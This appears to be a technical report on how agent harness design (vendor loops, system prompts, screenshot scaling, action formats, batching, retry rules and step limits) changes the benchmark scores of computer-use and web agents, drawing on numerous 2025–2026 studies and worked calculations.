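According to AWS, Amazon's Nova Act runs the loop and operates the browser, so it makes at least two of the eight decisions for the evaluator. That description doesn't cover how it retries, what it keeps in memory or when it abandons a task. An evaluator needs to get these details from Amazon for the exact SDK version under test and shouldn't assume they match another vendor's software.

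### Switching off parts of an agent program

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what an evaluator can change in a vendor's program. In its test, models followed directions to move simulated robots through 3D scans of real buildings. The loop has the same structure as on the web. The model requests a camera image, requests some moves, looks again, and stops when it determines that it has arrived.

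The team wanted the same conditions in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI's Codex command-line program, and mini-swe-agent, an open harness of a few hundred lines of code. In each, it gave the model the same task briefing and the same two tools, and allowed 500 movement steps and 200 model calls per attempt.

The Claude Agent SDK allowed nearly all of this. Zhou and colleagues replaced its system prompt with their briefing, which removed the product persona (the instructions that make the model behave as a particular product). They disabled the built-in tools and enforced the cap of 200 calls. They also deleted any API key from the environment, because the program might otherwise have used the key instead of the team's subscription to access the model.

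The team could make fewer of the changes in Codex. It could confine Codex to a read-only sandbox and stop it from adding a repository's documents to the prompt. But it couldn't remove the persona, so it had to put the briefing in an ordinary user message. It also couldn't remove the built-in shell tool, which lets the model run commands, or cap the number of model calls. Codex also updates itself, so the team recorded the version used for every run. For later runs, it kept the program file fixed and stored a hash, a short code that changes if the file does.

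The shell tool could have given the Codex runs an extra ability, but according to the logs, models used it in only two of several thousand attempts. The missing cap probably had little effect too, since the number of calls stayed far below 200, though it could matter much more on longer tasks. The persona's effect is unknown because every Codex run included it.

Some differences came from the accounts and default settings. OpenAI didn't serve the plain gpt-5.6 model to subscription accounts, so the Codex runs used the variant gpt-5.6-sol, with reasoning effort at Codex's default of "low". The mini-swe-agent runs sent no reasoning setting, so they used the API's default. Mini-swe-agent also stopped itself after 2,400 seconds, while the other two programs could run for another 600 seconds before the team's software shut them down. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe their results as a comparison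 of complete systems.

Even the program that was easier to work with, the Claude Agent SDK, changed during the study. With one build, a 25-turn attempt used 328,000 input tokens because the SDK resent every earlier image on each turn. With a later build, an attempt of the same length on the same route used 80,000. The model also changed, from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but the team attributes the drop to how the SDK handles history. An evaluator who recorded the SDK's name but not its build would have missed this change.

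The Codex and Claude Agent SDK columns in the next table describe these robot tests. "Not documented" means that neither the OpenAI pages discussed above nor the team's account of its set-up covers the point, not that the software does nothing.

| Question | OpenAI client library with computer toolset | OpenAI Agents API | Codex command-line program | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who repeats the loop? | The library | OpenAI's servers | Codex | The SDK |
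| Who writes the system prompt? | The evaluator writes the request | The evaluator adds instructions; replacing the harness's own prompt is not documented | OpenAI; the persona can't be removed | The evaluator, by replacing it |
| Who performs the actions? | The evaluator's driver | The sandbox, or the evaluator's application for function tools | The evaluator's tools, plus a built-in shell | The evaluator's tools |
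| Who handles failed calls? | The library, with a retry count that the evaluator can set | OpenAI | Not documented | Not documented |
| Who trims the history? | Not documented | OpenAI | Codex | The SDK, differently in different builds |
| Who decides to stop or ask? | The model, the step limit or the evaluator's approval code | The harness, which can pause for the evaluator's application | The model or a time limit; no cap on calls | The model or a cap on calls |
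| What can the evaluator log? | Every action that reaches the driver | Events, saved items and traces, but not whether command output was cut | Tool calls and tokens, but no direct count of model calls | Model calls and tokens; a separate count of reasoning tokens only in some builds |
| Can the evaluator fix the version? | Yes | Not documented | Yes, by fixing the program file | The team recorded the version of each run |

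When OpenAI launched the Agents API, it promised "versioned access" to new capabilities with each model release and said it would keep improving the harness. Evaluators cannot tell from these statements whether they will be able to return to the September harness in December.

### Why a product can differ from the model in the API

Vendors often offer the same model through an API and in a finished product, but a test of one is not necessarily a test of the other. This problem arose in *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents respond to manipulative web design, such as a preselected protection plan. The benchmark has 313 tasks on 55 live consumer websites, and a browser extension inserts the manipulative element into each page.

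One of their agents was OpenAI's sample loop with the computer-use-preview model. Operator, OpenAI's browsing product, used the same model, but the team cautions that the sample agent's "behavior may differ as we lack access to that implementation". The sample loop had the advantage of running in the team's own browser, with the extension installed, alongside the other agents. Xue and colleagues tested Operator itself instead, so they measured the product that people used but saw less of how it worked.

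The robot tests show that a product can differ from the API model in ways such as having a persona, extra tools, or a different model variant or reasoning setting. None of these differences predictably raises or lowers the score. A product may score higher on a benchmark because its vendor tuned the loop, or lower because the vendor added precautions that suit real customers.

Requests for confirmation are one such precaution. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it completes a payment, submits something to a third party or solves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. The agent can log in to a site without asking again if the original task allowed it. In an unattended benchmark nobody is there to answer, so the evaluator has to decide in advance what should happen when the agent asks.

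In SusBench, the OpenAI agent often asked for confirmation, although the tasks were specific enough not to need it. Guo and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, reply automatically. It answered "yes" to requests for permission and "no" to offers of further help, and it answered anything else with brief guidance, such as to do what seemed most appropriate. This kept attempts from ending early, but it also simulated a user who approves every request for permission, which is a strong assumption in a study of manipulation. If an agent noticed a suspicious charge and asked whether to accept it, GPT-5-mini could have approved a charge that a real customer would have refused.

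The set-up is also hard to repeat. OpenAI announced that it would shut down computer-use-preview on 23 July 2026, and developers who move to a newer model have to change the tool definition and the code that performs actions as well as the model's name. A comparison of the old agent's score with a new one would therefore reflect changes to the loop as well as improvement in the model. Google DeepMind's document links to the exact saved revisions of the agent code used in its tests, so a later evaluator can recover the loop, though not a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

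## Prompts, screenshots and actions: what the loop shows the model and lets it do

In May 2026 Anthropic raised its published score for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, without changing the model. The score was 78.0 percent at the model's launch in April, according to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, and 82.8 percent in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. In between, Anthropic had changed its own harness. It fixed a bug that kept the zoom tool from working properly with batched actions (several actions in one reply), and it raised the model's output limit from 16K to 128K tokens per turn. After rerunning earlier models, the company concluded that it had been "underreporting OSWorld performance across our model families".

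The 4.8-point difference equals about 17 of the benchmark's 361 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent in the repaired harness, only 0.6 points above Opus 4.7. Compared with Opus 4.7's old score, it would have appeared to lead by 5.4 points, mostly because of the harness change. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 percent, so the revision also moved Opus 4.7 from just below GPT-5.5 to about four points above it. Anthropic took GPT-5.5's score from published results, so any similar fault in the harness used to produce that score would remain uncorrected.

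An output limit can lower a score because the model's reasoning and its requested action both count towards the limit. If the reasoning uses it up, the reply ends before it includes an action such as a click. OpenAI's published loop then stops with an error, but a loop that treats any reply without an action as the final answer could record the attempt as finished. In a trajectory, this failure appears as a reply with no action and a token count equal to the limit.

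Average token counts can hide individual steps that reach the output limit. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, capped most models at 16K output tokens. Opus 4.8 averaged about 2,200 per step, but a few difficult steps could still have reached the cap. Anthropic doesn't report the effects of its two changes separately, so the token limit's share of the 4.8 points is unknown.

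### Instructions and tool descriptions

A system prompt can supply rules and hints that the model couldn't get from the page. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) removed general guidance from the prompt of an agent working in simulated floorplans. In one run, the success rate fell from 66.2 to 61.8 percent, and the average number of model calls per task rose from 26.4 to 28.7.

Other experiments found smaller or opposite effects. In *Harness^2* (2026), removing prompt components lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 2.3 points on web tasks and by 1.5 points on average across coding, web and office work. Removing the harness's scripts lowered it by 3.7 points on average. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which a new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points, while new tools raised it by 3.3.

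The same wording can also affect two models differently. Anthropic warns on its launch page for Opus 4.7 that prompts written for earlier models may produce unexpected results, because Opus 4.7 follows instructions literally where its predecessors interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. It advises users to adjust their prompts and harnesses. If an evaluator uses one old prompt for both generations, the comparison may favour the model that the prompt suits.

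Tool descriptions matter for a similar reason. The model uses them to determine what each action does and which arguments it takes, so a vague or incorrect description tends to produce malformed requests. The trajectory would then show errors, such as an invalid argument to a scroll or click command, even when the model has chosen a sensible next action.

The prompt also has to match the action list. When Google DeepMind removed the "search" and "navigate" actions to keep Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on Online-Mind2Web's starting sites, it also deleted the sentences about them from the prompt. Otherwise, the model might have wasted steps requesting actions that no longer existed. Deleting only the sentences would not have been enough, because the model could still have found the actions in its tool list and used them to leave the site.

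The team made no other changes to the prompt for this benchmark. Three people judged each attempt, and the model completed 69.0 percent of the tasks by majority vote. Removing a shortcut such as web search probably makes some tasks harder, but Google DeepMind reports no score with the two actions restored, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The AndroidWorld prompt did much more. It set the date to 15 October 2023 and gave the model nine instructions, several of which could decide whether an attempt succeeded:

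- Scroll down before concluding that something isn't available.
- Save any changes unless the task says otherwise.
- Use the Settings app, not the quick settings panel, to change a setting.
- Do nothing if the task is already complete.
- Give the answer by itself, without formatting or extra punctuation.

A model without the fourth hint might switch off a setting that was already correct. The fifth could matter if a grader compares the answer's exact text. These are all reasonable instructions, but the score describes Gemini with this advice, and a team that ran the same model with a one-line prompt would be running a different test.

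### Can a competitor adapt a rival's tool fairly?

Google DeepMind also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on AndroidWorld, through Anthropic's computer-use tool. It gave Claude the same hints, changed the answer rule to ask for a plain-text paragraph, and added phone actions in the format Claude's tool already used. For example, Claude's long press, like its ordinary click, took a pair of coordinates, while Gemini's took separate x and y values. Both vendors' models worked from screenshots alone, on the same kind of emulated phone and with the benchmark's default step limit.

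These choices gave Claude the same information as Gemini in a format that suited it. The main weakness was that Claude's tool still offered eleven unsuitable actions that its prompt prohibited. Some, such as pressing a key or double-clicking, are common on a desktop, so a model with extensive desktop training might keep requesting them. An evaluator can check for this by counting prohibited requests in the trajectories.

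It is harder to show that a competitor put equal effort into both set-ups. The shared prompt started as Gemini's prompt, and Google DeepMind doesn't report how many versions it tried for either vendor's models. A company could spend weeks adjusting a prompt for its own model and an afternoon adapting it for a rival's, then publish two nearly identical prompts that don't reveal the difference in effort.

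Researchers who aren't vendors face the formatting problem too. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) uses one fixed prompt for models that return a click position, but gives UI-Venus its native prompt because it normally returns a box. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) changes only the sentence about coordinates in its prompt. Claude receives a frame of 705 by 1567, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS use the screenshot's actual pixels, and other models use a grid of 1,000 by 1,000.

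A sensible standard for competitors, too, is to give each model the same task, information and permitted actions, and let it answer in the format it handles best. A competitor can meet that standard and publish the evidence. To support a claim about a rival's best performance, it would also need to run the rival's recommended prompt, let the rival review the set-up, or give the work to an outside evaluator. Google DeepMind had an outside evaluator, Browserbase, run all three vendors' tools for its web benchmarks.

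### Screenshot size and missed clicks

Models often receive a smaller image than the one the harness sent. If the harness then reads the model's coordinates as positions in the original image, every click lands in the wrong place. For an image that keeps its proportions, the correct conversion is

$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{model}} \times \frac{W_{\text{sent}}}{W_{\text{seen}}}, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = y_{\text{model}} \times \frac{H_{\text{sent}}}{H_{\text{seen}}}$$

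where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image that the harness sent or the model saw.

*WebFovea* (2026) describes a harness with this fault. The harness sent screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the API appeared to shrink them to about 1440 by 810, so the harness needed to multiply the model's coordinates by 4/3. In one example the model chose (284, 396), but the correct position on the screen was (379, 528). Without the conversion, the click landed 95 pixels too far left and 132 too high.

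The researchers found the error by sending the model an artificial image with six markers at known positions. The coordinates it returned needed correction factors of 1.324 horizontally and 1.350 vertically. When they sent a 1440 by 810 image, the factors were 1.010 and 0.993, so the model had been locating the markers accurately.

They then compared the old harness with a version containing the fix on 24 development tasks. Successes rose from 8 to 20, as the agent solved 12 new tasks and lost none. The share of tasks that reached the step limit fell from 67 to 4 percent, because the agent no longer spent its steps repeating clicks that missed. If the new version had made no difference, the chance of all 12 changes going the same way would be about 1 in 2,000. The sample is small and the new version may have contained other improvements, but a fault this severe could easily change a score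 by more than the gap between two leading models.

Upgrading a model can introduce the same fault. Under Anthropic's limits for the Claude 4.6 models, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrinks to roughly 1430 by 804, and a harness has to multiply the model's coordinates by about 1.34. Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, so the same screenshot fits without shrinking. A harness that kept the old multiplier would click too far right and too low, and the newer model would look worse at using a screen. Shrinking the screenshot in the evaluator's own code avoids this, because the evaluator then knows exactly which image the model received.

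The pattern of misses helps to identify the cause:

| Pattern in the trajectory | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Misses grow in proportion to the distance from the top-left corner | The harness uses the wrong image size |
| Every click misses by the same distance in the same direction | The screenshot and the click area start at different points, for example because only the screenshot includes the browser's toolbar |
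| The horizontal and vertical positions are swapped | The model and the harness use a different coordinate order |
| Many clicks land on one fixed point, whatever the target | The model falls back on a default position |
| Clicks land on nearby elements, in varying directions | The model confuses the target with its neighbours |
| The click lands on the target but nothing changes | The page or an embedded frame ignores the click |

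An evaluator needs several clicks to tell a model's error from a scaling fault in the harness. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model correctly described where a "Notifications" entry was in a sidebar but gave the wrong coordinates for it. A single click from a harness with a scaling fault would look much the same, because sound reasoning would also be followed by a miss. Some model faults are easier to recognise, such as when Llama-3.2-V returned the position (0, 0) on about 46 percent of the diagnostic items in *GUI-Primitives* (2026).

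Small targets remain difficult even with the right conversion. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find interface elements that occupy, on average, less than 0.1 percent of a high-resolution screen. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 scored 79.5 percent without tools and 87.6 percent with Python, which a model can use to crop and enlarge an image. Opus 4.8 scored 82.3 percent without tools and 87.9 percent with Python. A harness without such tools would therefore make the newer model's advantage look larger, at 2.8 points instead of 0.3.

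### One small model, two very different scores

Prompts and coordinate formats also interact. The blogger andersonbcdefg tested Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open model, on grounding, which means finding the point on a screen that matches an instruction. The model's published score on the OSWorld-G benchmark was 27 percent, and the blogger's own setup reached 43 percent.

The blogger explains the likely cause using another benchmark, Showdown Clicks, a set of about 500 screenshots, each with an instruction. General Agents, which created the benchmark, had published a score of 20 percent for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, which has 72 billion parameters. The blogger got 50 percent with the 3-billion-parameter version.

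General Agents' prompt, apparently adapted from an official Qwen example, offered many actions, including scrolling, waiting and typing. The blogger's prompt allowed only clicks, stated the image size and asked for the position in an XML format, which worked much better than plain "(x, y)" coordinates. Stating the image size probably contributed little. *GuirlVG* (2025) reports that adding it at test time raised a Qwen2.5-VL model's accuracy on a similar benchmark only from 87.4 to 88.0 percent.

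The 16-point difference on OSWorld-G can't be attributed to the coordinate format alone, because the blogger changed several things and doesn't describe the set-up behind the published score. A prompt that allows only clicks also removes the choice of action type, which a web agent has to make at every step, so the gain may be smaller on complete tasks. But the result is a good reason to try a model's preferred format before concluding that it can't find things on a screen.

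### Page text or pixels

A harness can also describe the page in text, as HTML (the page's underlying code) or the much shorter accessibility tree. Each form of input contains information the others may lack. A screenshot shows the layout, but the model has to work out exact positions. The text versions label each element with an ID, so the model can request a click on element 12 without giving coordinates.

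*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared these inputs on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks such as filling in forms and sorting lists. The harness and its 15-step limit stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the tree took about 6,700 input tokens per step and the HTML about 56,700.

| Model and reasoning setting | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
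| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7% | 32.1% | Not supported |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7% | 38.8% | Not supported |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4% | 27.6% | Not supported |

GPT-5.1 at its high setting beats gpt-oss-20b by 9.4 points when the loop provides the accessibility tree and by 45.7 points when it provides HTML. An evaluator could therefore report very different gaps between the same two models by changing only the page format.

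The errors help explain this. The HTML included styling information showing which elements cover others, and the stronger models made fewer clicks that another element blocked. Gpt-oss-20b more often requested IDs that didn't exist on the page, apparently because it lost track in the longer input. "Element not found" errors in a trajectory are therefore a reason to try a shorter page description, while repeated "click intercepted" errors suggest the model needs more layout information.

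The format of the text also affected the score. The models normally received the tree as indented text and the HTML with XML-style tags. When Enomoto and colleagues put the tree into tags too, GPT-5.1's score rose from 55.8 to 60.0 percent, and HTML's advantage fell from 17.5 to 13.3 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from the extra information in the HTML.

WorkArena runs on a single business platform, so these results may not carry over to the open web. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many commercial sites don't fully follow accessibility guidelines, which leaves gaps in their accessibility trees. According to *Region4Web* (2026), trees also give weaker cues on pages that draw their content as a single canvas. An agent that relies on the tree may then search repeatedly for a button that is plainly visible in the screenshot. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots in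 its main tests because they are available on every platform it covers. This makes the input uniform but favours models good at reading images.

### Code, browser commands or a mouse

The choice of actions can change a task more than the wording of the prompt. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, tested this with ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program companies use to manage orders and stock. They built three harnesses from one open-source agent toolkit. The coding harness let the model run commands and send requests to Odoo's API, the browser harness let it operate the web page through the accessibility tree, and the computer-use harness gave it only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. All three used the same tasks and the same grader, which checked Odoo's final records.

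The success rates below count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Harness | Opus 4.7 success | Opus 4.7 cost per task | GPT-5.5 cost per task | Higher success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60.7% | $5.37 | $5.28 | GPT-5.5 |
| Browser | 44.3% | $76.88 | $17.65 | Opus 4.7 |
| Computer use | 38.3% | $32.71 | $16.25 | Opus 4.7 |

Opus 4.7's success rate was 22.4 percentage points higher with code than with a mouse, at about a sixth of the cost. A short script can create many order lines at once, while an agent in the browser has to open and fill in the forms. That takes more steps, each of which can go wrong, and uses more of the one-hour time limit. The two models also swapped ranks, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did between SeeAct and Browser Use.

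Rana and Ivanov caution that they compared complete agent systems and didn't isolate the effect of the interface. The harnesses differed in what the model could see as well as what it could do. Still, for a company that uses Odoo and can give the agent access to the API, making it click through the website would be slower, more expensive and less reliable.

In a test of web agents, however, a coding tool can let a model bypass the skill being tested. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used 78 percent of its action budget on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 used 37 percent on these and 37 percent on the graphical interface. An evaluator who allows both methods should report how often each model used them. Otherwise readers may take a high score as evidence that a model is good at navigating websites when it mostly avoided navigating them.

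### Several actions in one reply

Batching saves model calls, but the model can't react to anything unexpected until it sees the next screenshot. In the hotel search, if clicking the destination field opens a cookie banner, the typing that follows may go to the wrong place. This fault shows up as a batch where the first action changes the page and later ones fail or affect the wrong element.

*OSWORLD 2.0* ran two Claude models with and without batching, at their highest reasoning setting and with a budget of 500 steps.

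| Model and action setting | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103.0 | 481.8 | $72.40 |
| Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 | $76.10 |
| Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 | 597.1 | $33.60 |
| Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | 318.4 | $35.80 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps for both models and slightly reduced the cost. The evidence that it improves success is weaker. With batching, Opus 4.8 completed about two more of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 about five more, but Opus 4.7's partial score didn't rise. Differences this small could be due to chance.

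Batching also complicates comparisons between vendors. GPT-5.5 always batched its actions in this test, while the Claude models did so only when the evaluator enabled it. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points in its single-action setting and by 5.2 points when both batched. Opus 4.8 fitted nearly five tool calls into each batched step, so two agents with the same step budget may be able to perform very different numbers of actions.

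## Retries, step limits and stopping

Suppose the agent in the hotel search clicks "Reserve" and the page doesn't change. The harness might click again, the model might try a different button, or the evaluator might discard the attempt and start over. A log can record any of these as a "retry", although they affect the score in different ways. The harness also sets how many steps the model has left to recover and what happens if the model stops and outputs a question.

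### Four kinds of retry

| Kind of retry | Example from the hotel search | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Resending a failed API call | The vendor's server returns an error, so the harness sends the same request again | Infrastructure |
| Repeating an action | The click on "Reserve" has no effect, so the harness or the model clicks again | The agent |
| Replanning within an attempt | The room has sold out, so the model goes back and picks another | The agent |
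| Restarting the whole task | A new attempt begins from the first page | Infrastructure if an outside fault interrupted the attempt; the agent if its own checker ordered the restart |

Resending a failed call gives the model no extra chance, because the first request never produced a reply. But if the harness resends a request because the reply was badly formed, the model gets a second attempt, and that help from the harness counts as part of the agent.

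The agent being scored is the model and harness together, so if the harness repeats failed clicks automatically, the score doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the failure. Letting the model decide whether to retry also has risks. In SusBench, Guo and colleagues describe agents that kept reloading a page with a manipulative pop-up until they reached their maximum number of retries.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 75 simulated healthcare administration tasks and gives the retry settings for one of its harnesses, built on OpenAI's Agents SDK. That harness could resend a failed model request up to ten times after a network error or certain server codes, such as 429 ("too many requests"). The wait grew after each failure, with a small random addition so that many programs wouldn't all retry at once.

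These settings apply only to the connection with the model. The same harness had a separate limit of 50 turns, and the team kept the SDK's default "stop on tool error" behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "up to ten retries" in a report how often the agent could repeat a click or restart a task.

### Sorting agent failures from infrastructure failures

An evaluator needs a rule for which failed attempts to score and which to rerun. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed one in *MultiVerse*. Their benchmark gives agents errands across 35 simulated services, such as Gmail and Slack, and they ran twelve models in five harnesses. The software records why each attempt ended.

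| Reason the attempt ended | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Rate limit, exhausted quota, timeout or error at the model's provider | Run again, never scored |
| Container or harness failed to start | Run again, never scored |
| Fault in the grader | Run again, never scored |
| Malformed or cut-off output, or a tool call the harness can't read | Scored as a failure |
| Refusal, including one from a content filter | Scored as a failure |
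| History too long for the model, or all 320 model calls used | Scored as a failure |

An agent should be held responsible for outcomes it could have avoided. Yang and colleagues gave every harness the same schedule for resending calls: up to ten tries, with waits that start at one second and double to a maximum of 30 seconds. The waits add up to about two and a half minutes, so an attempt can survive a short outage. Without a shared schedule, the comparison would partly have measured how long each harness kept retrying. One coding harness, OpenCode, had a defect that made it retry some errors without limit, which the team fixed before the reported runs.

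*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark about finding information in personal files, reruns a task after malformed output, an empty answer or a hard timeout, but not after a wrong answer. An agent that garbles one answer in ten would fail those tasks in MultiVerse but get another attempt at them in HippoCamp. Either rule can support a fair comparison if it applies to every agent. That condition isn't met if a vendor-run loop makes undisclosed retries after garbled answers and the open harness makes none.

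Evaluation software can also record failed calls as the model's decisions. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models manage stock in a simulated supply chain. During the first round, 22 of one DeepSeek model's 288 calls failed. The software treated each failure as an order for zero goods and logged a rule violation. A web harness would make the same mistake if it recorded a missing reply as the agent's decision to stop.

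The causes of failure in *MANGO Arena* also differed between models. One model, Luna, had exceeded its account's limit of 20 requests per minute, and its failures disappeared once the software respected the limit. In each of its remaining failures in the second round, DeepSeek used exactly 12,000 output tokens without producing a visible answer. Under MultiVerse's rule, Luna's failures would count as infrastructure failures and DeepSeek's as the agent's own.

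Under a generous rerun policy, an agent may get another attempt because of a fault it caused. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining computer networks, reruns an attempt only if something fails before the agent starts work. If the agent later cuts off its own connection, the attempt still counts.

Dropping faulty attempts without rerunning them can distort a score too. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and excludes the roughly 27 percent of attempts that hit infrastructure errors. If long, difficult tasks run into more faults, the remaining attempts will be easier than the full set. A reader therefore needs to know how many attempts an evaluator dropped, as well as the success rate on the rest.

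### How much small faults can cost

Even a low fault rate matters when one attempt needs many model calls. Suppose each call has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, an attempt takes 40 calls, and the harness ends the attempt at the first failure. The chance of getting through all 40 calls is

$$(1 - 0.005)^{40} \approx 0.818$$

About 18 percent of attempts therefore end early. An agent that would otherwise complete 60 percent of its tasks scores

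$$0.60 \times 0.818 \approx 0.49$$

or 49 percent. An 11-point loss could easily reverse a ranking, and nothing about the model or its choice of actions has changed.

The calculation assumes that each call fails independently and at the same rate, and that faults hit attempts that would have succeeded as often as attempts that would have failed. Real outages tend to affect many calls in a row, so the same average fault rate would end fewer attempts. If failing attempts run longer than successful ones, faults will also hit them more often. Both effects would make the loss smaller than 11 points.

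With one resend, a call fails only if both tries fail. If the two tries are independent, the chance of both failing is 0.005 squared, or 1 in 40,000, and the score recovers to 59.9 percent. During an outage the tries aren't independent, so harnesses wait longer before each new try.

Faults also lower the scores of agents that make more calls. Two agents might each complete 60 percent of tasks without faults, one using 20 calls per task because it batches its actions and the other using 80. With the same fault rate and no resending, the first would score 54 percent and the second 40. An evaluator could mistake this gap for an advantage of batching, although connection faults caused it.

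### How much a restart can add

A restart can raise the score well above what a single attempt would achieve. Suppose an agent completes 60 percent of tasks in one attempt. Its harness has a checker, perhaps a second model, that triggers one restart if it classifies the attempt as failed. The checker catches 70 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of successes. After a restart, the harness keeps the second attempt's result.

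| First attempt | Share of tasks | Next step | Final successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, and the checker accepts it | 57% | Keep the result | 57.0% |
| Succeeds, but the checker flags it | 3% | Restart | 1.8% |
| Fails, but the checker accepts it | 12% | Keep the result | 0% |
| Fails, and the checker flags it | 28% | Restart | 16.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 75.6% |

The score rises by 15.6 points with 31 percent more attempts. If a vendor-run loop made these extra attempts without showing them in the evaluator's record, they would be hidden retries. The evaluator might conclude that the vendor's software helps the model read pages or choose actions better, when the model had two chances at nearly a third of the tasks. A buyer may not mind if the restarts are safe and the price includes them, but a researcher would be attributing to the model a gain that came from the checker.

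The calculation assumes that a second attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time whether or not the first one did, and that the checker is equally accurate on every task. The first assumption is usually too optimistic, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

MultiVerse helps estimate the difference. When Yang and colleagues compared runs of the same model, harness and task, the outcome differed in 21.7 percent of cases. For an agent with a 60 percent success rate, two independent attempts would disagree 48 percent of the time. If the agent's attempts disagreed only 21.7 percent of the time, a failed task would succeed on a restart about 27 percent of the time, and the final score would be about 67 percent. The restart would still add seven points, less than half of what the simple calculation suggests.

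### Restarting after an order or a message

Both calculations also assume that the second attempt starts from the same state as the first. On a website this stops being true once the agent has placed an order, sent a message or changed an account.

Suppose the agent in the hotel search clicks "Reserve", the hotel accepts the booking, and the browser crashes before the confirmation page appears. The harness restarts the task, and the agent books a second room. A grader given only the second trajectory will record a success, even though a real customer would have paid twice. Closing the browser and clearing its cookies wouldn't cancel the first booking, because it is stored on the hotel's server.

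Duplicates can also turn a success into a failure. In one MultiVerse task, the agent has to send a link to a group chat, and the grading code requires exactly one new message there. If the first attempt sent the message and the second started with it still in the chat, even a perfect second attempt would fail. In the restart example, this could happen in the 3 percent of tasks that the agent had completed before the checker wrongly flagged them.

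Resending a failed model call carries less risk when the evaluator's program performs the actions, because the model has only proposed a click. Resending the click itself is riskier. If the connection drops just after the agent presses "Reserve", the booking may have gone through, so the harness should check for it before trying again. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, similarly allows a limited number of retries after connection errors but never automatically repeats a consequential action.

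The cleanest solution is to restore the environment before retrying. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, restarts interrupted runs from a new copy of the same initial state. Evaluators can do the same with simulated websites such as those in REAL. On live sites they can delete a shopping basket or cancel a booking, but they can't unsend an email. In χ-Bench, too, handing a case to the next role is final within an attempt. But Chen and colleagues give every attempt its own database and discard it afterwards, so mistakes don't carry over to the next attempt.

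### Step budgets on OSWorld-Verified

An agent needs spare steps to repeat an action or replan, so the step limit determines how many mistakes it can recover from. OSWorld-Verified, the corrected desktop benchmark, is a useful test of this because its maintainers ran several models with different step limits. The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' results kept by a company that makes web agents.

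| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when the budget rose from 15 steps to 100, while computer-use-preview gained 4.5, so the gap between them grew from 16.9 points to 32.4. A reported gap is therefore incomplete without the step budget.

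Changing the step limit can also reverse a ranking. AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small specialised model that could also act through code, beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.0 points at 15 steps but lost to it by 10.1 at 50, although its own score rose slightly, from 46.9 to 48.0 percent. Evaluators who raise the limit shift the advantage from agents that work quickly to agents that can recover from mistakes.

The two small declines between 50 and 100 steps don't show that extra steps do harm. For computer-use-preview, the 0.8-point drop equals about three tasks, and its two runs at 100 steps had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Most other entries come from one run, so the standard deviation of 0.0 that the board lists for them doesn't measure variation between runs.

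Task length helps explain why most of the gains come early. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, only about 12 percent of OSWorld's tasks need more than 20 actions even when done as efficiently as possible, and 5 percent need more than 50, so about 7 percent need between 21 and 50. Yet Sonnet 4.5 gained 15.2 points when its step limit rose from 15 to 50. If each step held one action, at least half of that gain came from tasks that an efficient user could finish in 20 actions or fewer. The model apparently needed the extra steps to look around, wait or correct mistakes.

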